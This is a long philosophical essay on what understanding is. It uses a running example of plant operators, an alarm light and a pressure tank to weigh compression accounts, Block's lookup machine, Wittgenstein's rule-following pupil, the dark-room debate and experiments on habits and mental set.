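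However, patterns in a notation needn't be trivial. In 1913 the logician Henry Sheffer showed that a single connective meaning "not both", written ↑, can replace "and", "or", "not" and the other logical connectives. For example, "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). The vocabulary shrinks, which lowers L(M), but ordinary statements get longer, which raises L(D|M). The smaller vocabulary isn't worth the longer statements in everyday reasoning, but the fact that one connective is enough is a real discovery for someone who wants to understand logic itself.

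### A substitute for watching people for years

Queloz and Beckmann begin by asking why we have a concept of understanding. People rely on one another's work, so they need to know whom to trust and learn from. They are looking for robust competence, which Brandom and Koralus think is all we should care about, but a track record is a poor guide to it.

A person's mental model is quicker to check. If the supervisor has to leave one operator alone during a storm, she can ask each of them what would happen to the tank if the bulb burned out. Asking takes a minute, whereas she might wait years to see how they handle a jammed switch. Queloz and Beckmann propose that the concept of understanding developed as a proxy for robust competence. The concept picks out one source of robust competence, and we have separate words for others, such as strength and skill.

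Queloz and Beckmann then use this idea to explain human understanding. A useful model has to predict well (predictivity) and be small enough to remember and work with (storability-cum-manipulability). These two pressures don't explain why people care so much about elegant principles, so Queloz and Beckmann add two social ones. An expert needs to be able to show quickly that she understands, or others will have little reason to trust her (demonstrability), and a teacher needs to be able to pass the model on (transmissibility). Kepler's laws do well on all four, since they predict where Venus will be, and people can remember them, state them briefly and teach them.

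Queloz and Beckmann call understanding "opaque" when a model predicts very well but is too complicated for anyone to follow. They expect this kind of understanding when only predictive accuracy matters, and they put large climate models and many deep learning systems in this category. Newton's understanding was "elegant" because it was both simple and accurate. A historian's understanding is often "schematic" because her simple models of how wars break out predict only a little.

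Queloz and Beckmann mention the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who argues that a system can predict the next word of a text well only if it understands the reality behind the text. His example is a detective story, where predicting who did it takes some grasp of the facts, lies and motives. For Queloz and Beckmann, whether the system understands depends on whether it has compressed the structure of that reality or only patterns in the words. They had already asked this question in 2025 about the internal workings of language models.

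It isn't always clear who has opaque understanding. A scientist can run a climate model and report its forecasts without being able to follow how the model produced them. Wilkenfeld says that someone who only knows which button to press doesn't understand much, since the program does the predicting. If anything understands the climate in this case, it would have to be the program.

### The definition, and people who can't state their principles

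Queloz and Beckmann define a cognitive system as understanding a domain if and only if it has a structure-sensitive mental model that helps it predict and compress data in that domain. They count the understanding as deeper if the model is more compressed, gives lower surprisal on new data, and applies to a wider range of data.

This emphasis on compact models may leave room for practical wisdom if the models can be tacit. Aristotle described a person who knows what to do in particular cases without applying rules, and we would surely say that she understands people. Queloz and Beckmann allow mental models to be tacit, and give the example of a chess grandmaster's sense that a position is good. They also count a wise person's sense of what a situation calls for, such as which remark would calm a quarrel, as a kind of prediction. Wisdom is harder to put into principles than physics is, but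 people who want to teach it or justify their decisions keep trying.

They also argue that the wise person must have compressed her experience, because she copes with cases she hasn't met before. This is less convincing. Someone who remembered every quarrel she had seen, and did whatever had worked in the most similar one, would also cope with some new cases. She would need a good sense of which quarrels are alike, and perhaps the compression is in that sense of similarity. But then very little is left of the idea that a model has to be compact. Dreyfus would object for a different reason, because he thought experts cope without any internal representation of the situation.

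### A narrow model that is always right

By this definition, Ames seems to understand how his panel behaves, though not deeply. He expects the light to go out when he turns the valve, and it does. His model correctly relates the valve to the light, makes each alarm predictable and takes almost no effort to remember.

That is harmless, since someone can understand a light and a handle. It is harder to say whether Ames also understands the tank. On 1,000 occasions the pressure was high when the light was on, so his rule about the light would have predicted the pressure as well. Queloz and Beckmann could compare him to the stenographer, who found a pattern in the signs but missed what they were about. But the link between the light and the pressure is a real regularity at the plant, and Kepler too found regularities that he couldn't explain. Kepler's laws, though, also hold for planets he had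 never heard of, whereas Ames's rule stops working if the switch breaks.

The verdict on Ames therefore depends on whether nights with a jammed switch belong to the domain. Wilkenfeld faces the same issue in a footnote about 22 data points scattered around a curve. A quadratic equation captures the trend. A tenth-degree curve fits the points better, but partly by following random errors. Wilkenfeld concedes that the tenth-degree curve gives more understanding of "these data and no other". The quadratic is better for understanding how the data fit into the wider world.

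By the same reasoning, if we wanted someone who understood just those 1,000 alarms, Ames would be at least as good a choice as Carr, and Ames's model is shorter. But a supervisor wants to know who understands the situation with the tank tonight, when the switch could jam. This suggests that if the concept of understanding exists to help us find people we can rely on when conditions change, the domain should include the changes we might need them for.

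This view has the drawback of making understanding depend partly on other people's needs. Suppose an operator has the same rule as Ames, but works at a plant in a town where it never freezes and switches never stick. She might count as understanding her tank until the company moved her and the equipment somewhere colder. Wilkenfeld would accept something like this, since he thinks the standard for understanding varies with the context in which we ask about it. Still, it seems odd to say that a cold winter could take away her understanding, and more natural to say that it showed how little she had understood.

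Queloz and Beckmann also list signs of understanding. Most of them, such as explaining a principle or answering "what if" questions, resemble the abilities that Alison Hills requires, and Ames would probably do badly on them. But the list also includes patterned error. People who understand something make mistakes that reflect the assumptions in their model, while people who don't understand it make erratic ones. Ames's mistakes would be perfectly patterned, because he would go wrong whenever the light did. That is good evidence that he has a model, but it leaves open whether the model is of the tank.

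In *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, Walters (2025) imagines a person who, unlike the one considered so far, would never fail. She deals with the real world, and everything she predicts is right, without effort, as if an oracle were telling her what would come next. Walters compares this to an extreme version of doing a very familiar task in a very familiar place. Walters sees no reason to deny that this person understands her surroundings, but finds the case unsettling.

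Walters argues that people innately expect the world not to stay uniform. A situation that fulfilled all of a person's expectations would therefore also have to surprise them, and then some other expectation would fail. She concludes that such a situation is logically impossible. But her argument applies only to people who expect to be surprised, and people can lose that expectation about particular things, as Ames seems to have done with the tank.

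A simpler reason for the unease may be that the description doesn't say where the correct predictions come from. If an oracle supplies them, the person is like the scientist who only knows which button to press. She has accurate expectations but no model of her own, so she meets neither Queloz and Beckmann's definition nor Wilkenfeld's. If she works the predictions out from a grasp of how the things around her depend on one another, she understands those things, and it would be strange to deny this because she is never wrong.

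### The dark room

Some theorists think that everything a mind does, including understanding, aims to reduce surprise. The neuroscientist Karl Friston holds that all living things act to reduce a quantity called free energy, which sets an upper limit on surprisal. They can do this by changing their expectations to fit the world, or by acting so that the world fits their expectations.

The standard objection is that the surest way to avoid surprise would be to stay in a dark, silent room. People don't want to do this, and most would find it unbearable after a few days.

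In the conversation with Thornton and Clark, Friston replies that the objection rests on a confusion between two quantities. One is how much a creature's sensations vary, H(s), which is low in a dark room. The other is how surprising those sensations are on average given the creature's model of the world, H(s|m). A creature whose model predicts food, movement and company will find an empty room very surprising and leave. A dark place is unsurprising only to a creature adapted to live in one, as some cave animals are. By reducing surprise, creatures keep to what Friston and colleagues call "well-trodden paths", which differ between species.

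In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone doubt that this is enough. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's point that hunger is easy to predict, because it gets steadily worse until you die. Avoiding surprise would therefore not make a hungry person leave the room. If Friston answers that people leave because they predict that they won't stay, the theory can explain anything. By the same reasoning, we dance because we predict that we won't sit still. Sun and Firestone compare this answer to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When people did things that nobody rewarded, Skinner said that they were reinforcing themselves, and Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement" then explained nothing.

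They also ask why a thirsty person should drink. According to the theory, she predicts that she is drinking, finds that she isn't, and removes the error by drinking. But she could also remove it by dropping the prediction, which is usually easier.

In reply, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), say that minds are built to make optimistic predictions. A starving person's body still expects adequate blood sugar, so firmly that looking for food is easier than giving up the expectation. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), add that reducing prediction error in the long term requires curiosity now, which is another reason to leave the dark room.

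Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), reject two defenses of the theory that people act to reduce prediction error, one based on optimistic predictions and the other on long-term learning. A prediction is optimistic only if it is about something the person wants, so optimism brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. The theory also has trouble with pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask her friends to stop her, but the theory implies that she should drink more to reduce her error. Long-term learning can't explain why a dying patient takes the trip she has always wanted to take.

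These objections seem strong against the claim that people want only to avoid surprise. They don't refute Queloz and Beckmann, who say that a good model makes a domain less surprising, not that avoiding surprise is all we want. But Friston's reply also affects their view. If cave animals are rarely surprised because they stay in caves, an agent can keep its surprisal low without much of a model by staying in simple surroundings.

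The same could happen at the plant. Suppose Ames dislikes the cold and swaps shifts with Carr whenever frost is forecast. His nights are predictable, while she has to deal with sticking switches, frozen pipes and occasionally something she has never seen before. By the end of the winter her average surprisal could well be higher than his, although she understands the tank and he doesn't. For a fair comparison, we would have to test them both on the same nights, including the frosty ones.

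## Does understanding require coping with new cases?

If Ames and Carr worked the same frosty nights, Carr would cope better, and most people would take that as a sign that she understands the tank. But Carr would also fail on some nights, such as when solvent gets into the intake. So anyone who says understanding requires coping with new cases has to decide how new the cases may be.

### Descartes's universal instrument

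Descartes set a very high standard. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he described reason as a "universal instrument" that people can use in all kinds of situations. A machine, he thought, needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action. He concluded that in practice no machine could have enough arrangements to act in all the circumstances of life as our reason makes us act, so it would eventually fail at something, and the failure would show that it was a machine.

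Descartes applied the same test to animals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a kingfisher that, when diving for a fish, allows for the way water bends light. By his standard, this doesn't show that the bird is acting on a principle of optics, because it never uses the principle anywhere else. Ames is a little like the kingfisher, in that he opens the valve when someone reasoning about pressure would, but doesn't use the idea of pressure on any other occasion.

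Some researchers accept the test and argue that certain animals pass it. In one experiment, honeybees learned to choose the corridor whose colour matched the room they had entered through. When the experimenters replaced the colours with smells, the bees chose the corridor with the matching smell. They seem to have learned something about sameness, not only about colours.

Others, including Marc Hauser and Peter Carruthers, reject the test. They think reason is more like a Swiss army knife than a universal instrument, with specialised capacities for finding one's way, dealing with companions and so on. An animal might be able to find hidden food by ruling out the places where it isn't, but not be able to find a predator the same way. Descartes would have counted the failure with predators as evidence that the animal wasn't reasoning about food either. But if reason is a set of specialised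 capacities, the failure shows very little about whether the animal reasons about food.

People's competence also varies between domains, which supports this reply. Nobody concludes from a surgeon's trouble with tax forms that she doesn't understand kidneys. Similarly, Carr's helplessness with the solvent needn't count against her understanding of the tank. But the reply covers only failures in other domains. If an animal could find food by elimination only among the three boxes it had practised on, we would hesitate to credit it with even a specialised capacity for reasoning about food.

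### Six abilities

Recent philosophers have required much less than Descartes did. In 2016 Alison Hills listed six abilities that make up understanding why something is so. Let p be the fact someone understands and q the reason for it. In Carr's case, p could be that the light came on, and q that the pressure passed its limit and tripped the switch. On Hills's account, someone who understands why p can do the following.

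1. Follow someone else's explanation of why p. Carr could follow an engineer who told her how the switch works.
2. Explain why p in her own words, as Carr might to a trainee.
3. Conclude that p from the information that q. If Carr learns that the pressure has passed the limit, she expects the light to be on.
4. Draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case. If she learns that the pressure is over the limit and the switch has jammed, she expects the light to be dark.
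5. Give the right explanation, q, when told that p. Asked why the light is on, she says that the pressure has tripped the switch.
6. Give the right explanation in a similar but different case. Asked why the light is dark while the gauge reads high, she suggests a jammed switch or a dead bulb.

If Ames had memorized the manual, he could probably answer the questions about the ordinary case. Hills points out that people can know from a book that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat, without being able to make the connection themselves. Memory would help Ames much less in the similar cases, because the manual can't list them all.

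James Woodward's theory of explanation suggests why similar cases matter. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argued that an explanation must give information about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose the panel has a button for testing the bulb. Pressing it turns on the light but does nothing to the tank, so opening the valve afterwards would release no water. The rule "water comes if the light is on" fails here, while "water comes if the pressure is high" still holds. Woodward would say that only the second rule explains the water.

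For Woodward, a relationship can explain something even if it holds under only some changes, though it explains better the wider that range is. A spring's force grows in proportion to how far it is stretched, and this explains a good deal about springs even though it stops being true when a spring is stretched too far. So his theory requires some success beyond the actual case, but not Descartes's universal instrument.

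Someone could answer Woodward's questions correctly and still make no use of the answers. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, includes this use in the definition of understanding. On this account, a person understands why something is so only if she has a representation of a successful explanation and can use it to form rational intentions across a range of conceivable conditions. Carr would have to be able to say that the light might be wrong and to decide to read the gauge for that reason.

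### Is this a kind of know-how?

All these accounts mention abilities. Emily Sullivan accepts Hills's list of them but doesn't conclude that understanding is a kind of know-how. She distinguishes the intellectual ability to reach a correct judgement from the ability to handle things. A pottery student can understand why the clay has to be in the centre of the wheel before she raises the sides, even if she can't centre it herself. The abilities on Hills's list are all intellectual, and Sullivan thinks even knowing the colour of a traffic light requires abilities of that kind.

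This seems right about the operators. Carr could demonstrate all six abilities from an armchair, even if she had never learned to turn a stiff valve.

Sullivan's treatment of similar cases is less convincing. She argues that coping with them requires no further ability, because any real ability survives small changes in conditions. Her example is a man whose house burned down when old nine-volt batteries sparked and set fire to their cardboard box. She says that if he can explain that, he can also explain why the house would have burned if the batteries had been lying in newspaper.

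His young daughter poses a problem for this argument. He has told her that batteries caused the fire. Suppose he is always right about such things and she always believes him. If the cause had been faulty wiring, he would have told her so and she would have believed him. Her belief about the cause would therefore still be correct if the facts were different. But she has no idea whether newspaper would have burned like cardboard, or whether the batteries in the television remote are dangerous. Being reliably right about the cause doesn't give her the ability to deal with similar cases, which is much of what her father has and she lacks.

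Morita (2024), who examines Sullivan's argument, points to another difference. Whether someone knows a fact depends on how she came to believe it, so she may not know it if she reached the truth by luck, but luck seems compatible with understanding. Carr might have learned about the switch from another plant's manual, which was delivered by mistake and happened to describe her own plant perfectly. One could doubt that she *knows* how the switch works, but it would be harder to deny that she understands it, since she would handle every new case just as well.

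### Understanding without an explanation

Hills's list also requires a person to give explanations, but Peter Lipton argued in 2009 that someone can understand why a thing happens without having an explanation. He identified understanding with the benefits an explanation brings, which he took to be knowledge of causes, of what is necessary, of what is possible, and of how different things fit together. He then looked for other ways to get those benefits.

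One of Lipton's examples is retrograde motion, in which a planet seems to move backwards against the stars for a time. He said he understood why this happens only after seeing a planetarium demonstration. A person can grasp the cause from a moving model without being able to put it into words. Lipton also used Galileo's argument that heavy things can't fall faster than light ones. If they did, a heavy stone tied to a light one would have to fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone, because the light one would hold it back, and also faster, because the two together weigh more. The argument shows that the speed of fall can't depend on weight, but it doesn't explain why bodies fall as they do.

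Boyd may have some understanding of this sort. She has learned how the noise depends on the relief valve by turning the valve when she hears groaning at night. Lipton thought people could gain tacit knowledge of causes by manipulating things. It would be harsh to say she understood nothing about the noise just because she couldn't explain it to a trainee.

Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, accepts that Lipton's examples of understanding without explanation are possible but argues that explanation remains the ideal, because for each of them there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would provide the same understanding and more. Khalifa also observes that Lipton's other ways of gaining understanding don't always work. For example, many people can manipulate a bicycle well enough to ride it without understanding the physics that makes riding possible.

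Lipton's examples weaken the claim that understanding requires being able to explain, but not the claim that it requires coping with new cases. If someone who has watched the planetarium show can't explain why the planet turned back, we would find out whether she understood by showing her another planet and asking where it would appear to go. When understanding is tacit, coping with new cases may be the only evidence of it we get.

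### A machine with an answer to everything

If coping with new cases is such good evidence of understanding, perhaps it is all there is to understanding. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus noticed a relevant weakness in Descartes's argument, which is plausible only if a machine has fairly few states. A modern computer has so many that it could in principle respond to what would look like an indefinite number of situations. (Dreyfus suspected that responding to new sorts of situations depends on having a body and being able to act.) A machine might then pass Descartes's test by having a very large store of responses.

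Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described such a machine to show that good responses aren't enough. He was criticising a view inspired by Alan Turing, who had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. This test could fail a clever machine whose style gave it away, or pass a stupid one if the judge was gullible. So Block first improved the view by defining intelligence in conversation as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

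The number of sequences of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those that read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. To make the responses convincing, they imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

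Even if the judge invents a sentence nobody has ever uttered, or mentions something absurd from twenty minutes earlier, the machine will have a sensible reply. It has the capacity that the proposal identifies with intelligence. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only looks things up. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

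Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant roughly the possession of thought or reason, but his example works at least as well for understanding. The machine that imitates Aunt Bertha could talk sensibly for an hour about pressure, switches and gauges without ever using a grasp of how any of them depends on another.

### Could there be such a machine?

Block roughly estimated the machine's size. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, the programmers would have to consider (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

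Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation. Shieber assumed that people speak at 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2^16.7, or roughly 100,000. Even if the machine filled the universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, a very generous assumption because that unit of space is so small, it would run out of replies after about 37 seconds. A machine that size would also be too big for signals to reach the stored reply and return in time, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius with more realistic storage would last less than six seconds.

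Block's answer to the problem of size is that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. A definition of life that made paper clips alive would be wrong even if nobody had ever made a paper clip. His answer works against the definition, but it doesn't weaken the value of coping with new cases as evidence. If someone talks sensibly with us for an hour about things we have just made up, Shieber's figures show that she can't only be looking up stored replies.

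Block also gave examples that need less storage. One is a computer that starts with the positions and velocities of all the particles in your body and calculates how they will move, including the ones in your typing fingers. It could do this for years by solving the same equations repeatedly. Block thought this machine wouldn't be intelligent either, since it would be calculating the paths of particles rather than doing philosophy as you do. This is much less obvious than his verdict on the lookup machine, because the calculation would reproduce every step of your reasoning, down to the neurons. Many people who agree with him about the lookup machine would hesitate to agree here.

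### Who did the thinking?

Someone might object that the lookup machine does show intelligence, but only that of its programmers. Block agrees, since if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He denies that the same is true of every machine people design. If engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own no matter how much her parents did to produce it.

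He compares the lookup machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. The man lets one grandmaster open, repeats that move against the other, and then plays the second grandmaster's reply on the first board. He will have a good answer to positions no one has ever seen, but in effect the grandmasters are playing each other.

*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) rules out tables that programmers, or any other sentient beings, created by acting out replies to all the possible inputs. A computer model of a human mind could fill in the table instead. The paper argues that if we were willing to credit that model with mental states, we should be willing to do the same for a faster version of it, and that the table might be such a version. So we can't simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

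The argument seems to confuse thinking with a record of it. Carr might leave a note by the panel that reads "if the pipes groan and the light is dark, check the gauge". She had to think to write it, but Ames can follow it without repeating her thinking, and the note itself doesn't think. The same is true of a table that covered every possible night, since it would be a very long note.

Block's machine also differs from a person who copes with something new. Its programmers prepared a reply to each of the judge's remarks in the first hour, so none of those remarks is new to the machine, even though they are new to the judge. When the judge types one more sentence after the hour is up, the machine has no reply. So the example refutes the idea that responding well to everything is enough for understanding, but someone could still hold that responding well to cases new to the agent is enough.

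That idea fails for a simpler reason. Suppose Ames has Carr's telephone number and calls her whenever a visitor to the control room sees or hears something strange. By following her instructions, he deals with jammed switches, fires and combinations of lights that neither of them has seen before. But he doesn't understand these cases any better than he did before he called. To judge whether someone understands, we have to know how they cope, which is also why Queloz and Beckmann treat understanding as only one source of robust competence.

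### The pupil who wrote 1004

Coping with new cases might still be necessary for understanding even if it isn't sufficient. But the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein showed a difficulty in saying how much of it is necessary. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagined a teacher who has taught a pupil to continue number series and tested him on numbers up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to keep adding 2 beyond 1000, and the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil doesn't see what is wrong. He says he is still doing the same thing, and that he thought this was how he was supposed to continue.

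The pupil's earlier answers fit what he is doing now. The teacher had in mind the rule 2n, where n is a number's place in the series 2, 4, 6 and so on. The pupil's answers fit a rule that gives 2n for the first 500 places and 4n − 1000 after that. The two rules agree up to 1000, but then the first gives 1002 and the second gives 1004. Testing him up to 2000 would have exposed this pupil, but not one who changes after 2000. Any finite set of correct answers fits infinitely many rules.

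So no number of new cases could prove that the pupil had understood "add 2" as we do. But Wittgenstein didn't conclude that nobody understands it. Earlier in the book he says that we can't state how far a pupil must continue a series before we can say he has mastered it. In practice, teachers are usually satisfied after a few dozen correct answers, and they are usually right, because people with similar training tend to go on in the same way.

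Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), explained why appealing to what the pupil *would* write for every number, however large, doesn't solve the problem for people. Some numbers are so long that anyone would die before finishing the sum. People also make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and what they would write includes those mistakes as well as their correct answers. No one would understand addition if understanding it meant being able to give the right answer every time.

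Block makes the same point about conversation. Few people could keep up a sensible conversation for ninety years, and nobody could for five hundred. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky say that we can understand sentences of any length, if we set aside boredom, distraction, limited memory and death. Block accepts that we may have an unlimited capacity in this sense. But to describe it, we have to distinguish the part of the mind that handles language from the parts that interfere with it, and that means describing more than behaviour.

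Whether a mistake casts doubt on someone's understanding therefore depends on what kind of mistake it is. A child who writes 1003 after 1000 because he is tired will usually correct it when he looks again, and Ryle looked for that readiness to correct oneself in a skilled person. Wittgenstein's pupil writes 1004 and sees nothing to correct when he looks again. We doubt that he has understood for that reason, not because his error is larger.

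### Knowing what to do and being unable to do it

Suppose that Carr hears the groan, sees that the light is dark, realises that the switch has jammed, and then has a stroke that leaves her unable to move or speak. She doesn't cope with the new case, but she still understands it, because she is thinking about the gauge.

Block has a way of describing people like her. A disposition connects circumstances with behaviour directly:

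if the pipes groan, she reads the gauge.

A capacity connects them only when certain internal conditions hold:

if her muscles work and the pipes groan, she reads the gauge.

After the stroke, Carr still has the capacity to cope with new cases, though she no longer has the disposition to do so. So the case of a person who can't act doesn't count against the claim that understanding requires that capacity.

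Panic is a harder case than paralysis, which leaves Carr's reasoning as it was. Panic may stop her from reasoning, or even from noticing that the light and the gauge disagree. We could add "if she is calm" to the conditions, which seems fair to a student who knows her subject and freezes in an exam. Yet if panic stops Carr from reasoning, we might say that she understands the tank but not her situation that night, because she never connects what she hears with what she knows.

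We also have to limit the conditions we add. "If the pipes groan and someone has told him what the light indicates, he reads the gauge" may well be true of Ames. By adding enough conditions, we could credit anyone with the capacity to do almost anything. Block acknowledges that his account needs clarification about which internal states to include. A reasonable restriction would let the added conditions remove an obstacle to using what the person has already grasped, but not supply anything she hasn't grasped. We could then add that Carr is calm, but not that someone has explained the light to Ames, since the explanation gives him part of the understanding we were testing for.

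### Which new cases are fair?

The same restriction suggests that a new case is a fair test if what the person is supposed to understand, together with what she can find out at the time, settles what she should conclude. To apply this standard, we first have to say what she is supposed to understand. For the operators, it is the situation with this tank and this light.

An alarm on a colder night than usual is a fair test but a weak one, because the practised response still works. New combinations of familiar signals are a better test. If the panel had 20 lights, each on or off, there would be 2^20 combinations, or a little over a million. An operator who had answered 1,000 alarms would have met fewer than one in a thousand of them, so she couldn't rely on remembering what to do each time. The test would be unfair only if it involved lights she wasn't expected to understand.

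A jammed switch is also a fair test, even if no switch has jammed at the plant before. Understanding the light includes grasping that the pressure controls it through the switch, and anyone who grasps that can work out what a faulty switch would do. But the test is fair only if the operator has some way to discover the fault. If the gauge had also failed and the pipes were silent, Carr would be as unconcerned as Ames, and we couldn't hold it against her.

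The night of the fire tests whether Carr can use what she knows about the valve for a new purpose, since the manager wants the tank kept above its usual limit. It is fair to expect her to see that she should leave the valve shut, but not to guess that the manager's aims have changed or to agree with them. If she refuses because she thinks the tank might burst, she may understand it better than the manager does.

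In the remaining case, there is solvent in the intake. The tank's pressure doesn't determine how to deal with that, so Carr could fail completely and still understand what we said she understood. Someone who claimed to understand the whole plant would be expected to handle it, since the intake is part of the plant. Still, Carr should recognise that an unlit alarm light doesn't show whether the water is safe to drink. If she told the town that all was well because no alarm had come on, she would have misunderstood what the light indicates, which was part of what she was supposed to understand.

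## What happens when practised people and animals meet something new?

Psychologists can create a new case instead of waiting for an event like a frost. They give people or animals a lot of practice under fixed conditions, then change one thing and watch what happens. In some experiments the goal changes, as it did on the night of the fire, and in others a familiar cue now requires a different response. They have also studied a case that the operators never faced, in which the practised response still works but is no longer the best one.

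### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people solved puzzles about measuring water. Each puzzle gave the capacities of three jars, A, B and C, and an amount to measure out. In a typical practice puzzle, A holds 21 units, B holds 127, C holds 3 and the target is 100. You fill B and pour off enough to fill A, which leaves 106. Then you fill C from B twice, which leaves 100. The other practice puzzles have different numbers, but the formula B − A − 2C solves them all.

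Next comes a puzzle with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The formula still works:

49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20.

But it is much easier to fill A and pour off C once, since 23 − 3 = 20. In another puzzle, the jars hold 15, 39 and 3 units and the target is 18. The formula works here too, but so does adding A and C.

People who haven't practised the formula usually find the easy solution. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) recounts that people who had succeeded with the formula tended to go back to it. (*Einstellung* is German for a mental set.) When Luchins told them "Don't be blind", more than half found the easy solution, A + C.

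That warning contains no information about jars. The people it helped must already have known enough to find the short solution, but their practice had kept them from looking for it. We can't tell whether the same was true of the people it didn't help.

The practised solvers also had no reason to be surprised, because the formula kept giving the right answer. Luchins included one puzzle where it fails. The jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25. The formula gives 42, so anyone who tries it can see the error, and only A − C works. This puzzle tests understanding better than the one with a target of 20, because someone who uses the long method when it works and drops it when it fails may understand the jars well, despite wasting a little effort.

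Luchins said that extra practice with the formula made no difference, but he hadn't studied this systematically. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil gave different people different numbers of practice puzzles, from none to 20 or more. They found that more practice led to worse performance afterwards, so the effect seems to be a matter of degree.

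People can also stay attached to a practised formula, and miss a shorter solution, even while describing what they are doing. In *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*, Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020) asked one group to think aloud, and its members were as attached to the formula as people who did not think aloud.

Using real jars may weaken the mental set, though the evidence is mixed. Luchins and his wife Edith tried them in 1950 and were disappointed with the results. *Einstellung defused* reports that in two later experiments the set was weaker for people who worked with jars at a sink. If so, a practised person is more likely to find the simple solution when she is holding the jars than when she is reading about them, yet it would be strange to say that picking up a jar changes her understanding of volumes.

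Luchins accepted that habits are useful, but thought mechanization became dangerous when "the habit masters the individual". The puzzles alone don't show when that has happened, because a person might keep using a reliable formula just to avoid the trouble of looking for another.

### Rats and food they no longer want

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a test of whether an animal acts to get a result or merely responds to its surroundings. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then they made the rats ill after a meal of pellets, so that the rats no longer wanted the pellets, and gave the rats access to the lever again.

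During this final test, pressing the lever produced no pellets, so the rat could not learn on the spot that pressing now brought something nasty. It had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain that a rat passes the test only if it knows that its action leads to the outcome and can judge that outcome by what it currently wants.

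After moderate training, rats press less for food they no longer want. On our working description, they have a little understanding of the lever, since they grasp that the food depends on pressing it and can use this when their wants change. But the rats didn't stop completely, and Dickinson later said that he and his colleagues took the remaining presses to be habitual.

Later experiments showed that after much more training, rats may keep pressing for food they no longer want. Until the food loses its value, nobody watching could tell that these rats are worse off than rats with less training. If anything, they look more skilled. Ames is in a similar position on the night of the fire.

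The usual explanation is that two systems in the brain compete to control behaviour. One selects actions based on their expected results. The other links situations directly to responses, and each repetition strengthens the link until, for example, the sight of a lever is enough to make a rat press it. Damage to different parts of a rat's brain can impair one system and spare the other, which supports this explanation.

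Dickinson has suggested that a rat that has learned to press for food at a high, steady rate may gradually lose its knowledge that the food depends on pressing. It almost never experiences what happens when it doesn't press, so it stops getting evidence of the connection. In an experiment published in 2011, young children learned actions that played video clips, then watched one of the clips until they were tired of it. Children who had trained with a choice between two actions now avoided the one that played this clip. Children who had trained on one action at a time chose both equally often, as if they had lost track of which action did what.

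If Dickinson is right, unbroken success can make someone lose understanding they once had. Carr has opened the relief valve at all 1,000 of her alarms, so she has never seen what happens to the pressure if the valve stays shut. She may have learned this from a manual or worked it out, but nothing in her daily work would remind her of it.

Overtraining doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, rewarded rats after a certain number of presses. These rats kept pressing for the sake of the food, and their control over their pressing even seemed to grow with training. Habits form more easily when food becomes available after a period of time, so that pressing faster earns little extra. How often an animal has succeeded may matter less than whether it keeps seeing, in its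 routine, that the result depends on its action.

### Five attempts to give people a habit

When De Wit and colleagues began their work, only one experiment had shown that longer training made people less sensitive to a reward's loss of value, although one would expect such habits to be easy to produce in people. In that experiment, in 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they had had enough of it. People who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than people who had trained for one.

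De Wit and colleagues tried five times, with 304 participants in all, to produce the same effect.

In the first experiment, 74 students at Cambridge learned to press a foot pedal when a signal warned of an electric shock to one wrist or the other. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the student that no more shocks would come there. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the wrist that was still connected. The experimenters found no sign that students with more training had more trouble stopping.

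The second experiment tested 72 people using unpleasant noises. Some had four trials with each signal, and others had up to 96 over two days. Even the people with the most training could still ignore a signal that had become harmless.

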